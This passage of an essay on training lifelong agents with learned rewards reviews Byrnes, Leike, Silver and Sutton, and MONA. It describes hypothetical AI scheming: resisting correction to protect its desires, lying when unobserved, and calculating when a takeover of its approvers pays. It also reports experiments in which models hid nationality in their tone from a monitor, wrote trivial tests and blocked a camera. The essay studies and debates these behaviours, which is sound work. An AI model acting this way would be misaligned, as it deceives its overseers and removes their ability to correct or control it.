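The same idea underlies Byrnes's account of why most people care about others they can't see. In his thought experiment, Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for him ever to meet, and saves 100,000 people from HIV. He presses it. The offers get worse each day. By the tenth, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a bubble tea. He refuses, although nobody would ever know.

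Byrnes contrasts this with an imagined AGI whose reward depends only on outward behavior. When it breaks small rules and nobody notices, it learns that undetected rule-breaking is rewarded, which he argues would eventually lead it to scheme against its designers. Byrnes could also have pressed the button undetected, but he expects that the thought of the dying aliens would hurt him, as stubbing a toe does, even if no one found out.

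He thinks compassion begins with hardwired detectors in the brainstem that respond to human faces, voices and touch. While another person is present, these detectors train a predictor to recognize signs of a person in the learning subsystem's thoughts. When nobody is present, the predictor stops learning but can still respond to the thought of a friend who is abroad, or of an alien with no face.

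An example with invented numbers illustrates why the pause would matter. Suppose the thought of an absent friend in pain triggers the predictor at a strength of 0.9. If the predictor kept learning, the absence of a visible person would count as evidence that the response was wrong. At a learning rate of 0.05, 50 such thoughts would reduce the strength to about 0.07. If learning paused during these thoughts, the strength would stay at 0.9.

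This is a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has observed such a pause in the circuits Byrnes has in mind. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), his longest treatment of the subject, is a preprint described as a sketch in its subtitle. In an earlier post, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says his examples are meant to suggest the kinds of algorithm researchers should look for and are not complete or accurate descriptions. The thought experiment also relies on how he expects he would act.

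A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* replied that culture shapes compassion much more than Byrnes allows. For most of history, people who lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer raised almost no objection, and few people today object to the suffering of farm animals. In the reader's view, concern for distant strangers spread through argument and example until some people came to feel it. These examples are a serious problem for any theory in which the mere presence of a suffering person teaches compassion, but they don't show that culture would work on an agent with no social drives. Byrnes could answer that sociopaths grow up in the same culture as everyone else without developing compassion.

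The disagreement affects how much a learned reward has to supply. If human values come mostly from culture, an agent that lived among people might learn what many of those values are, and the reward model would only need to make it care about them. If they come mostly from innate detectors, a few thousand comparisons would have to replace a mechanism that nobody yet understands.

Engineers could try to copy the pause. They already update a reward model only when judges provide comparisons, so in a sense it pauses most of the time. But Ibarz and colleagues found that agents learned to exploit reward models that stayed frozen. On Byrnes's account, the compassion predictor pauses only in situations where the evidence would mislead it, and starts learning again whenever another person appears. It may also be harder to exploit because it responds to a person's own thoughts. Even so, people can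 avoid the unpleasant feeling by not thinking about the victims, and they often seem to do this.

### Refusing to learn from a reward

Byrnes gives refusing an addictive drug as an example of a learned value overruling the reward signal. Refusing also keeps the reward from changing the person's mind, because someone who never smokes a cigarette never gets the nicotine reward that would have taught them to want more.

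Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, and says he avoids cigarettes for the same reason. The robot stayed out of the garden because it didn't know its estimate was outdated, whereas a nonsmoker like Byrnes avoids cigarettes on purpose, understanding that smoking would change what they want. People can be seen doing this in everyday life, but the explanation in terms of reward and value is Byrnes's.

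An agent with a learned reward could avoid its judges' feedback to keep its values from changing, much as a nonsmoker avoids cigarettes so as not to start craving them. Suppose a household robot has come to value reorganizing the kitchen, and it knows that complaints lead to comparisons that make this less rewarding. It could reorganize the kitchen only when nobody would record a clip. The comparisons might all be accurate, but they would never cover the behavior that needed correcting. An agent that understood its own software could also reduce its learning speed directly, which a person can't easily do.

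Byrnes thinks AGIs would tend to protect their desires in this way, because an agent that wants something in the distant future is more likely to get it if it keeps wanting it. He adds that people are a partial exception, since they resist brainwashing but often accept that their desires will change over the decades and think of the change as growing wiser. So an intelligent learner need not resist every correction, though it's unclear from the human case which drive makes people willing to change.

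If an agent did protect its desires, the order in which it learned them would matter a great deal. Once it understood itself well enough to protect them, it might preserve desires learned from its earliest comparisons, when its judges had only incompetent behavior to choose between.

### Rewards that depend on the current goal

Many neuroscientists would object to treating the reward function as a fixed part of the brain. The measured activity of some dopamine neurons closely matches the prediction errors in reinforcement learning, which is the main reason for applying the theory to the brain. But this match doesn't show where the reward comes from. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield ask how a biological system's reward function is designed and why the same thing is worth more to an animal in some circumstances than in others. They review theories in which animals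 keep track of their current and desired states and try to reduce the distance between them.

Hunger and thirst offer a simple example. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin define reward as the approximate ability of an outcome to bring the body back to its internal balance:

reward = distance from balance before − distance from balance after

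If someone is 3 units short of sugar and 4 units short of water, their straight-line distance from balance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units.

| What the person does | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats 3 units of sugar while thirsty | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Drinks 4 units of water | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Eats 3 units of sugar after drinking | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Eats another 3 units of sugar | 0 | 3 | −3 |

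The same sugar is worth 1, 3 or −3, although the rule never changes. A rule like this could be entirely innate, so a reward that depends on circumstances doesn't by itself contradict Byrnes. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* goes further and notes that the environment doesn't assign a value even to food. Animals presumably evolved internal ways of evaluating it. In one version of the theory, the external reward is always zero, and everything an animal experiences as reward is a form of potential-based shaping.

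A judge's comparisons depend on circumstances in the same way. If a robot fetches its owner a sandwich in one clip and a glass of water in the other, the better clip depends on whether the owner is thirsty. A reward model without this information learns the average preference and will often be wrong.

Other research suggests that people can turn a goal they have just been given into a reward. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, had people learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract image that the instructions had labeled the goal for that trial. People learned from these images even though they had no earlier value, but less well than from points.

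In the first of six experiments, 54 people learned worse as the number of pairs of goal and non-goal images in a block rose from one to four. The second, with 51 people, kept the number of images the same and changed the rule that identified the goals. People learned better when the rule used one feature, such as the color purple, than when they had to consider color, shape and fill together. Molinaro and Collins think people first hold the goals in working memory and then condense them into a simple rule that can act as a reward function. They leave open how the brain does this.

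Such reward functions are neither innate nor learned through association with food or money. If people routinely build them, a fixed set of drives doesn't fully explain human reward. Byrnes could reply that the images acquired learned value because participants already wanted to do well, and that this wish came from innate social drives. The two experiments don't rule that out. Their participants were young adults pressing keys in a short task, with goals an experimenter chose.

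In the second experiment, a simple rule made learning easier and was always right. A learned reward can also rely on a simple rule, but that rule may be wrong outside the training data. The reward model for Tien's feeding robot relied on one that was right only for the spoon positions in its training clips.

Molinaro and Collins had argued earlier, in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023), that goals shape which situations and actions a learner distinguishes as well as what it finds rewarding. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* questions equating goals with rewards. It describes goals as preferences over patterns that extend through a stretch of experience, and treats maximizing total reward as one special case. For example, a person who wants a varied week can't tell from any single hour whether the week was varied. Comparisons of whole weeks might capture that goal, but a reward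 model that adds up a score for every step would struggle to do so unless it also received a record of the days before.

### Evolution's tests and a designer's budget

The table below starts from Byrnes's account of innate drives, and its last column shows how much of that account is based on measurement.

| | Innate drives | Reward model fitted to comparisons | Basis for the claims about innate drives |
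|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what supplies the ground truth? | Circuits that genes specify | People who compare clips | Stimulation studies support this for drives such as thirst, but its extension to all motives is Byrnes's hypothesis |
| When? | Throughout life, whenever a detector responds | In batches, which may become rarer | Everyday observation for pain and hunger |
| What does the signal depend on? | The state of the body, separate senses and learned predictors | Usually recorded behavior | Researchers have measured the separate senses, while the predictors are a hypothesis |
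| Can it respond to thoughts? | Yes | Usually not, though engineers could add the agent's internal features | Hypothesis, with some support from songbirds |
| Can updates pause in chosen situations? | Yes, for compassion | Engineers can stop the fitting, but would have to decide when | Hypothesis |
| How was it tested? | On whole lives, by natural selection | Mostly on single tasks, within a development budget | Inference from evolution |

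If a species has 10,000 animals in each generation and lasts for a million generations, natural selection tests its drives on 10 billion lives. A company that simulated 1,000 household robots for 20 years each would have only a ten-millionth as many lives, and they would test only one version of the reward.

Evolution, however, favored drives that led to surviving offspring, and an individual's happiness or kindness mattered only as far as it helped with that. The brain therefore shows that a reward signal can keep a learner working through a long and varied life, but not that anyone can choose what such a learner will want. Human compassion is encouraging because it shows that a reward function can produce real concern for others, at least in many people. Nobody had to specify that concern in advance, but evolution would have selected against it if it had left people with too few surviving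 offspring.

Innate drives also fail when the world changes faster than genes do. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the herds arrive at the wrong time. People's drive to eat calorie-dense food now leads them to processed sugar, much as the reward for hitting targets led an agent to circle a lagoon. Designers can refit a reward model within days of noticing that it has gone wrong, whereas evolution takes many generations to change a drive.

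## Arguments about lifelong agents that do not yet exist

Designers can correct a reward model only if they notice an error in it and the agent doesn't prevent the correction. Nobody can test whether a very capable lifelong learner would allow correction, because no such agent exists. Researchers have to reason from how reinforcement learning works, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

### The case for training a reward model alongside the agent

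Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed reward models as a long-term way to make agents follow their users' intentions, including agents that outperform people in many fields. A user would keep giving feedback while the agent learned, so the reward model and the agent would develop together. They assumed that a model can learn a person's intentions accurately enough, which they considered plausible because most people learn what others intend, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

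Leike and colleagues give a short argument that a suitable reward function exists. Given a list of every life history in which the agent behaves acceptably, a reward function could reward the agent every few steps as long as its history was on the list. The best policy for that reward would never leave the list. As they acknowledge, the argument doesn't show that a network could represent such a function, or that people could teach it with a practical amount of feedback. A further gap is that the list would exclude the history in which the household robot left a tap running behind the shed, but a reward model that saw only the camera's recording couldn't tell that history from an acceptable one.

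For tasks that people can't judge unaided, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on narrower tasks help people judge the next agent. If an agent wrote a fantasy novel too long for people to read and rate, one helper could summarize the plot, another check the grammar and a third describe how the characters develop. Each helper has an easier job than the novelist, and people can train it with its own reward model. A helper that condensed a month of a robot's gardening into a page would also make long behavior easier to judge. But if the helper overlooked a tap left running, the next reward model would learn that running taps don't matter. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors would accumulate, and suggest training some helpers to look for what others have missed.

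They also expect that a capable agent might need less feedback than a simple one. If it had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation to do its work, people might only have to point it toward them. But they don't claim the plan will succeed, and they say its greatest weakness may be that the agent can exploit errors in the reward model.

In a discussion under his post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes accepts the assumption that judging is easier than doing for much commercial work, since a person can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He rejects it for research on AI safety, where experts have disagreed for years because incorrect arguments can be convincing. A lifelong learner would probably do both kinds of work, so people's comparisons would be more trustworthy for some of its projects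 than for others.

### Rewards built from heart rates and exam results

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience instead of human data. The reward would come from measurable signals in the world, such as profit, energy use or health data. A neural network would observe the agent's dealings with the user and its surroundings, then select and combine signals to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wanted to get fitter, or on exam results for one learning Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

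People could give that feedback as comparisons, which would make the proposal related to the 2017 method. But people would use the comparisons only to choose the reward, and the measured signals would supply it at each step.

Byrnes objects that an agent could raise every one of these signals in ways the user would hate. The table gives his examples.

| Signal | What the user wants | Another way to raise the signal |
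|---|---|---|
| Steps on a fitness tracker | More walking | Attach the tracker to a paint shaker |
| Hours of sleep | Better rest | Drug the user |
| Spanish exam results | To learn Spanish | Bribe or threaten the examiner |
| Reported satisfaction | To be satisfied | Force the user to report it |

Silver replies to part of this in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He considers the thought experiment of a machine that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. He says that if the machine's overall goal were human well-being and it received people's distress signals, it would change its combination of signals as soon as the paperclips began to upset anyone. Byrnes answers that an agent could also reduce distress signals by modifying the people who send them.

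Byrnes imagines the proposal as a system that sets weights on perhaps 100 signals, and calls this space of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination leads to dangerous behavior, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help. This inference is valid, but the conclusion depends mostly on the premise that every combination is dangerous. Byrnes supports that premise with examples and a challenge to propose a reward he can't find a way to exploit, and he admits that he is guessing at the details of a vague proposal. He also thinks that a good reward function probably exists. The acceptable-histories argument also suggests that one exists, although no weighted sum of heart rate and exam results could represent that reward.

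Choosing among flawed rewards also helps if each flaw shows up before it does much harm. If a robot shakes the user's fitness tracker to earn reward, the user notices that they are no fitter and changes the reward. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop and agrees that it has worked well so far. He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee that its designers will intervene, because the agent can then plan around them. The disagreement is therefore more about how long people would keep the power to replace a reward than about whether any single reward is perfect.

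### How far ahead the agent looks

Byrnes extends this argument to reward models in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world, so any reward model fitted to video clips is behaviorist. By scheming he means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. He argues that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that score highly on their reward, and that power over the people and machines that set the reward would improve almost any score. An agent that learned to seek approval could threaten the person who approves. One that learned to write good scientific papers could copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could earn money and hire ghostwriters. Byrnes doesn't consider this part of the argument conclusive, because training often fails to find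 the most rewarding strategy.

Taking control of the approval system is worthwhile for an agent only if it counts reward far enough ahead. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 points of approval a day. Gaining control would take 30 days, during which the agent would earn nothing, and would bring 1 point a day afterwards. If the attempt failed, people would switch the agent off, and it would earn nothing more.

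| Days of reward that count | Honest work | Takeover that always works | Takeover that works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 42 | 30 | 24 |
| 150 | 105 | 120 | 96 |
| 365 | 255.5 | 335 | 268 |

With an 80 percent chance of success, the takeover pays only if the agent counts more than 240 days.

One commenter who objected to Byrnes's argument was evidently Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind. The comments are unsigned, but Byrnes thanks a "Rohin" for revisions that match the objections. Shah argued that training rewards an agent for what it did over a limited period, and that agents should want power only if it increases their reward within that period. The period is short at present, but another commenter expected it to grow to a year or even ten, because many of the most valuable jobs can't be broken into short pieces.

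Byrnes replied that the length of training doesn't limit how far ahead an agent can plan, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. This is a good counterexample to a strict link between the two, but children have innate drives and a culture full of careers to imitate, so it doesn't show that an agent with a learned reward would form such plans. The link matters less for the household robot, because its designers would want it to care about results years away and would probably train it to.

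As a different defense, Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent with a world model should rate imagined futures using its current reward model. If the robot considers threatening its owner into giving better feedback, it gains nothing from the higher ratings that would follow, because a future reward model would produce them. The current model should give a low score to a future with a frightened owner, if it generalizes correctly to a scene that no judge has seen. But the same calculation can give the robot a reason to resist honest corrections. If its current reward model favors reorganizing the kitchen, that model will also give a low score to a future in which people have refitted it and the robot does laundry instead.

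### Approval that doesn't wait for results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, accept that people may be unable to detect an agent's misbehavior and try to remove the incentive for it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest

reward now + expected reward from all later steps

whereas a MONA agent picks the action with the highest

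reward now + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer, who may be a person or a model, judges how useful an action is likely to be in the long run. The agent can therefore learn to work toward distant goals, but only through steps whose value the overseer can recognize.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Here is an example with invented numbers:

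| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors trivial tests because they make the next step easier. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn the same reward of 0.9, so training doesn't push the model toward either. In the experiment, the model with ordinary training wrote trivial tests, and its code failed a better set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

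In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the training data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and the English applicant's with more doubt, then used that difference to decide. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

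These results come from tasks with two steps. A third experiment used a longer task in a small grid world, where an agent could block a camera with one box and then earn the reward twice. The agent failed if it looked ahead too little and its approval signal was poor. It did the job as intended when it looked ahead a moderate amount, but blocked the camera when it looked too far ahead. When the approval signal was noisier, the agent had to look further ahead to do well.

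A lifelong learner could use this method, because an agent can learn for decades without optimizing for more than the next step. People could compare pairs of actions, and a reward model fitted to their answers could supply the approval. But the judges would have to approve each action without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided next, the model went back to its hidden use of nationality. The need to judge without seeing results conflicts with one remedy for short clips, in which the garden owner waits to see whether the tomatoes rot before judging how the robot watered them. Waiting gives the owner better information, but it also gives the robot a reason to influence how the tomatoes look.

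The method doesn't prevent bad behavior that earns reward in one step, such as flattery, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves the current action. The method may also reduce performance. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who made the same mistake could not have taught the program to play that move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend accepting this loss in today's systems, whose potential for harm they consider limited.

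Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks a powerful agent needs long-term goals of its own, and that removing them would remove most of what makes the agent useful. Shah thinks outcome-based training will cover fairly short periods anyway and still wants to use MONA. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, since a two-step programming problem requires little in the way of long-term goals.

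### Lies that people catch

Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for detected lies, and that an agent will learn the difference. Suppose a robot gains 1 point by falsely claiming to have done a chore and loses 5 if its owner finds out. The owner is at home half the time, and discovers 60 percent of false claims when at home and none when away.

| What the robot does | Owner at home | Owner away | Average |
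|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always claims the chore | −2.6 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Claims it only when the owner is away | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A robot that could tell when its owner was out would learn to lie at those times. If it couldn't tell, it would learn to be honest, because lying all the time earns less reward than honesty. Byrnes argues that we can't count on training to favor the simpler rule, "tell the truth", because reinforcement learning already produces rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

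Designers could set traps by making the agent appear to be unobserved. Byrnes thinks traps are a useful check but wouldn't change what the agent wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner whose guards have caught and punished him for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gates open and a bus waiting outside, the prisoner will leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him from wanting freedom.

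Byrnes also responds to a 2022 remark by Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments, who favored training only on "a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". Byrnes isn't sure what Christiano meant, but takes it to involve AI assistants that help people catch sneaky behavior. He grants that such assistants might keep an agent from going far wrong. But he argues that they would miss some violations, so the agent would still learn that undetected violations bring reward, and that the assistants might be scheming themselves.

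Shah replied that the assistants need only be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. He accused Byrnes of assuming that hostile AI systems have perfect abilities while helpful ones always have weaknesses. To avoid scheming assistants, he argued, designers could begin with a human overseer who isn't scheming and use each trustworthy assistant to help train the next. Byrnes conceded that this was a valid objection to what he had written and revised the section, though he doubts the plan for other reasons.

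The chore example supports Shah on one point. If an undetected lie gains the robot 1 and a detected lie loses it 5, lying lowers its expected reward once the owner catches more than one lie in six. With a loss of 50, the threshold falls to one in 51. But the owner has to reach that rate in every kind of situation the robot can recognize, and catching 60 percent of the lies told while the owner is home doesn't deter lies told while the owner is out. A growing set of assistants might check every kind of situation often enough, but a judge who sees half a percent of a robot's life through one camera almost certainly wouldn't.

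In response to these objections, Byrnes limited his claim to saying that the agent would like to escape if it were sure of success, not that it would ever get the chance. He compares it to a small child who enjoys climbing trees and says he wants to go to outer space. Stopping the child from taking a rocket is easy, but stopping him from ever wanting to go would mean keeping him off every tree and hill. The software assistant in the analysis by Lang and colleagues supports the first part of this comparison, since it learned to hide its errors because doing so was rewarded, but the step from small concealments to wanting power over the world rests on analogy.

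The same difficulty affects rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts, as Byrnes believes human social instincts do. A commenter pointed out that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, noting that curiosity also depends on an agent's internal state but does nothing to prevent scheming.

### A model with its judges' blind spots

Byrnes expects a reward model to be easier to fool than the people who labeled its examples. If an agent can mislead a person, it can mislead a network that imitates the person's judgments. Networks also give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and an agent trained against one will find those inputs. Designers could penalize unfamiliar behavior, but Byrnes objects that this would also prevent the agent from having new ideas.

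A commenter proposed a less blunt version in which the agent applies a penalty for its own uncertainty and can reduce that penalty by investigating. As a rule of thumb, the commenter suggested subtracting five standard deviations from the estimated reward. Suppose the robot thinks of a new way to preserve food and estimates its reward at 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The cautious score is 10 − 15 = −5, so the robot keeps its usual method, which scores 1. If it first tries the new method on a single jar, the standard deviation might fall to 1 and the score rise to 5, and the robot would then adopt the new method.

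This is a sensible way to allow new ideas without trusting them immediately, and it fits a lifelong learner better than a fixed penalty. It works only if the uncertainty estimate is right. In 2018, Leike and colleagues thought existing methods couldn't estimate uncertainty reliably enough in unfamiliar situations. If every judge made the same mistake, the reward model would be wrong with a small standard deviation, and the robot would have no reason to investigate.

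### The record of language models

Many companies have trained language models on human comparisons, and the models have not tried to seize power over the people who rate them. Byrnes gives two reasons why this record shouldn't reassure anyone about brain-like AGI. First, a language model trained this way gets most of its competence from imitating text, and the reinforcement learning is a weak addition. When pushed too far, the reinforcement learning makes the model repeat a word like "bean" endlessly, which is useless but harmless. A strong planner with the same flawed reward would find clever ways to exploit it. Second, ordinary training on comparisons rewards each response immediately, so it resembles MONA in giving little incentive for long-term schemes.

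The first reason depends on Byrnes's 2025 claim that reinforcement learning adds little to language models' abilities. He already made an exception for training on tasks with checkable answers, whose contribution he called small but increasing. The claim still looks reasonable for training on human preferences, which mostly changes how a model behaves, but it has become much harder to defend for reinforcement learning in general. By 2026, developers commonly used automatic checkers to train models for reasoning and multi-step work, and ran large-scale reinforcement learning on their most capable models. They would have little reason to pay for this if it added no ability. How much it adds is hard to isolate, because the training builds on what the model had learned from text.

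If Byrnes underestimated reinforcement learning, his warning becomes more relevant to language models. He says the scheming argument would apply equally to models whose competence came mainly from reinforcement learning. He also notes that models trained on problems with checkable answers had already often lied and cheated. The good record of preference-trained models would then be weaker evidence of how their successors will behave.

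Language models also differ from a lifelong learner in where their good behavior comes from. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* suggested that a model learns many possible ways to behave from text, and that later reinforcement learning selects among them. On that view, comparisons are already the main reason language models behave well. But a household robot that had learned nothing from human text would not have this range for its judges to select from.

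### Updating desires too much or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes uses "desires" to mean an agent's learned reactions to possible plans, stored in its value function. He separates the process that updates these desires from the one that updates the agent's knowledge. For example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what a person knows without changing what they want. The agent has to keep acquiring knowledge, but designers could limit how much its desires change.

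If an agent's desires keep updating, they fit the reward, including its mistakes, more and more closely. Stopping the updates leaves the agent with whatever it wanted at that moment, which may depend on the order of its experiences or on the random numbers used in training. Byrnes considers this unpredictability a fairly minor problem and worries more that the concepts behind the desires won't extend to new situations.

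Suppose comparisons have taught the robot to value looking after its owner's grandmother. In every clip, this meant keeping her safe, doing what she asked and keeping her company, so the robot never had to separate the three. One day she tells it that she wants to stop taking her heart medicine, and keeping her safe conflicts with doing what she asks. A person would consider the case from several sides and notice how they felt about each possibility, and those feelings would come partly from innate social drives. A robot with frozen desires has no equivalent source of guidance. If its desires can still change, its judges can tell it what to do, but it can also learn to exploit whatever they miss.

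Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because words like "flourishing" seem clear to them. When they ask whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, they are partly asking whether it seems good, and they answer from their own values. An agent that learned the concept from examples would have only the concept's associations to judge by. The concept could also break up when the agent's world model improved, as in the crises de Blanc described.

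Stopping training early does not avoid the dilemma. In some kinds of machine learning, a model learns the true pattern first and the errors in its data later, so engineers can stop before it learns the errors. Byrnes expects the opposite order for honesty. People are visibly annoyed when they discover that an agent has misled them, so the feedback is closely tied to whether they find out, and the agent may first learn to avoid being caught.

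Designers might instead look for a goal so precise that it would keep its meaning in any future. The goal would also have to be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly and useful enough to protect people from other dangerous AI systems. Byrnes knows of no goal that meets all three conditions.

Another commenter doubted that an agent would be unable to think through hard cases, since models such as Claude can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral questions using intuitions from text and training. Byrnes's post argues that many such questions aren't truly unfamiliar, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The commenter's example is still encouraging for an agent that starts from human text. A learner that started from nothing would need another source for those intuitions, and comparisons of clips would have to teach them one case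 at a time.

### Preferences as one drive among several

Comparisons could supply only part of a lifelong agent's reward. In the Silver and Sutton proposal, people's feedback would only adjust how the agent weighs measured signals. Fitting 100 such weights should take far fewer comparisons than fitting a large network, but the agent could pursue only goals that those signals captured. MONA also allows people's approval to be added to a task reward. A robot could earn measured reward for saving electricity and use approval to learn which savings its owners dislike. Someone would still have to set the relative size of the two rewards, which comparisons alone don't determine.

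Leike and colleagues suggest using people's judgments to forbid some actions. A penalty may not be enough. If a robot loses 100 points for disabling a smoke alarm but then earns an extra point per step because nothing interrupts its cooking, it has gained more than it lost after 101 steps. Blocking the action removes it from the robot's choices, however much reward would follow. But someone has to know in advance which actions to block, and a capable agent may find another action with the same effect, such as cooking where the alarm can't detect the smoke.

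Designers could also restrict comparisons to the agent's early life, when it is too weak to deceive its judges. The outcome then depends on which kinds of learning they stop.

| What stops after the early period | What continues | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | Learning from the fixed reward model | The agent exploits the model's errors |
| New comparisons and all changes to desires | Learning about the world | Old desires fit new situations badly |
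| New comparisons and any strong new desires | Learning about the world and forming weak desires | Weak desires add up |

Ibarz and colleagues tested something close to the first design when they trained new agents on frozen reward models, and some of those agents learned to exploit the models. The other two are closer to Byrnes's idea of installing a strong desire by editing the agent directly, then preventing that desire from fading and any other from becoming comparably strong. He thinks these limits needn't reduce the agent's abilities much, because planning can serve many of the purposes that new desires otherwise would. He has become more pessimistic about the idea since proposing it in 2023, mainly because of the problem of extending concepts.

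The third design has a weakness even if the early desires are good. Suppose the agent's early concern for its owner counts for 10 and every later desire can count for at most 1. If 11 later desires all favor the same plan, they can outweigh that concern. Over 20 years a household robot would form far more than 11 desires, so the designers would have to limit the combined strength of later desires as well.

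The designers would find it hard to choose the length of the early period. If they ended it after a month, the robot might not yet understand people well enough to learn concern for them from its judges. If they waited until it did, it might understand its judges well enough to mislead them.
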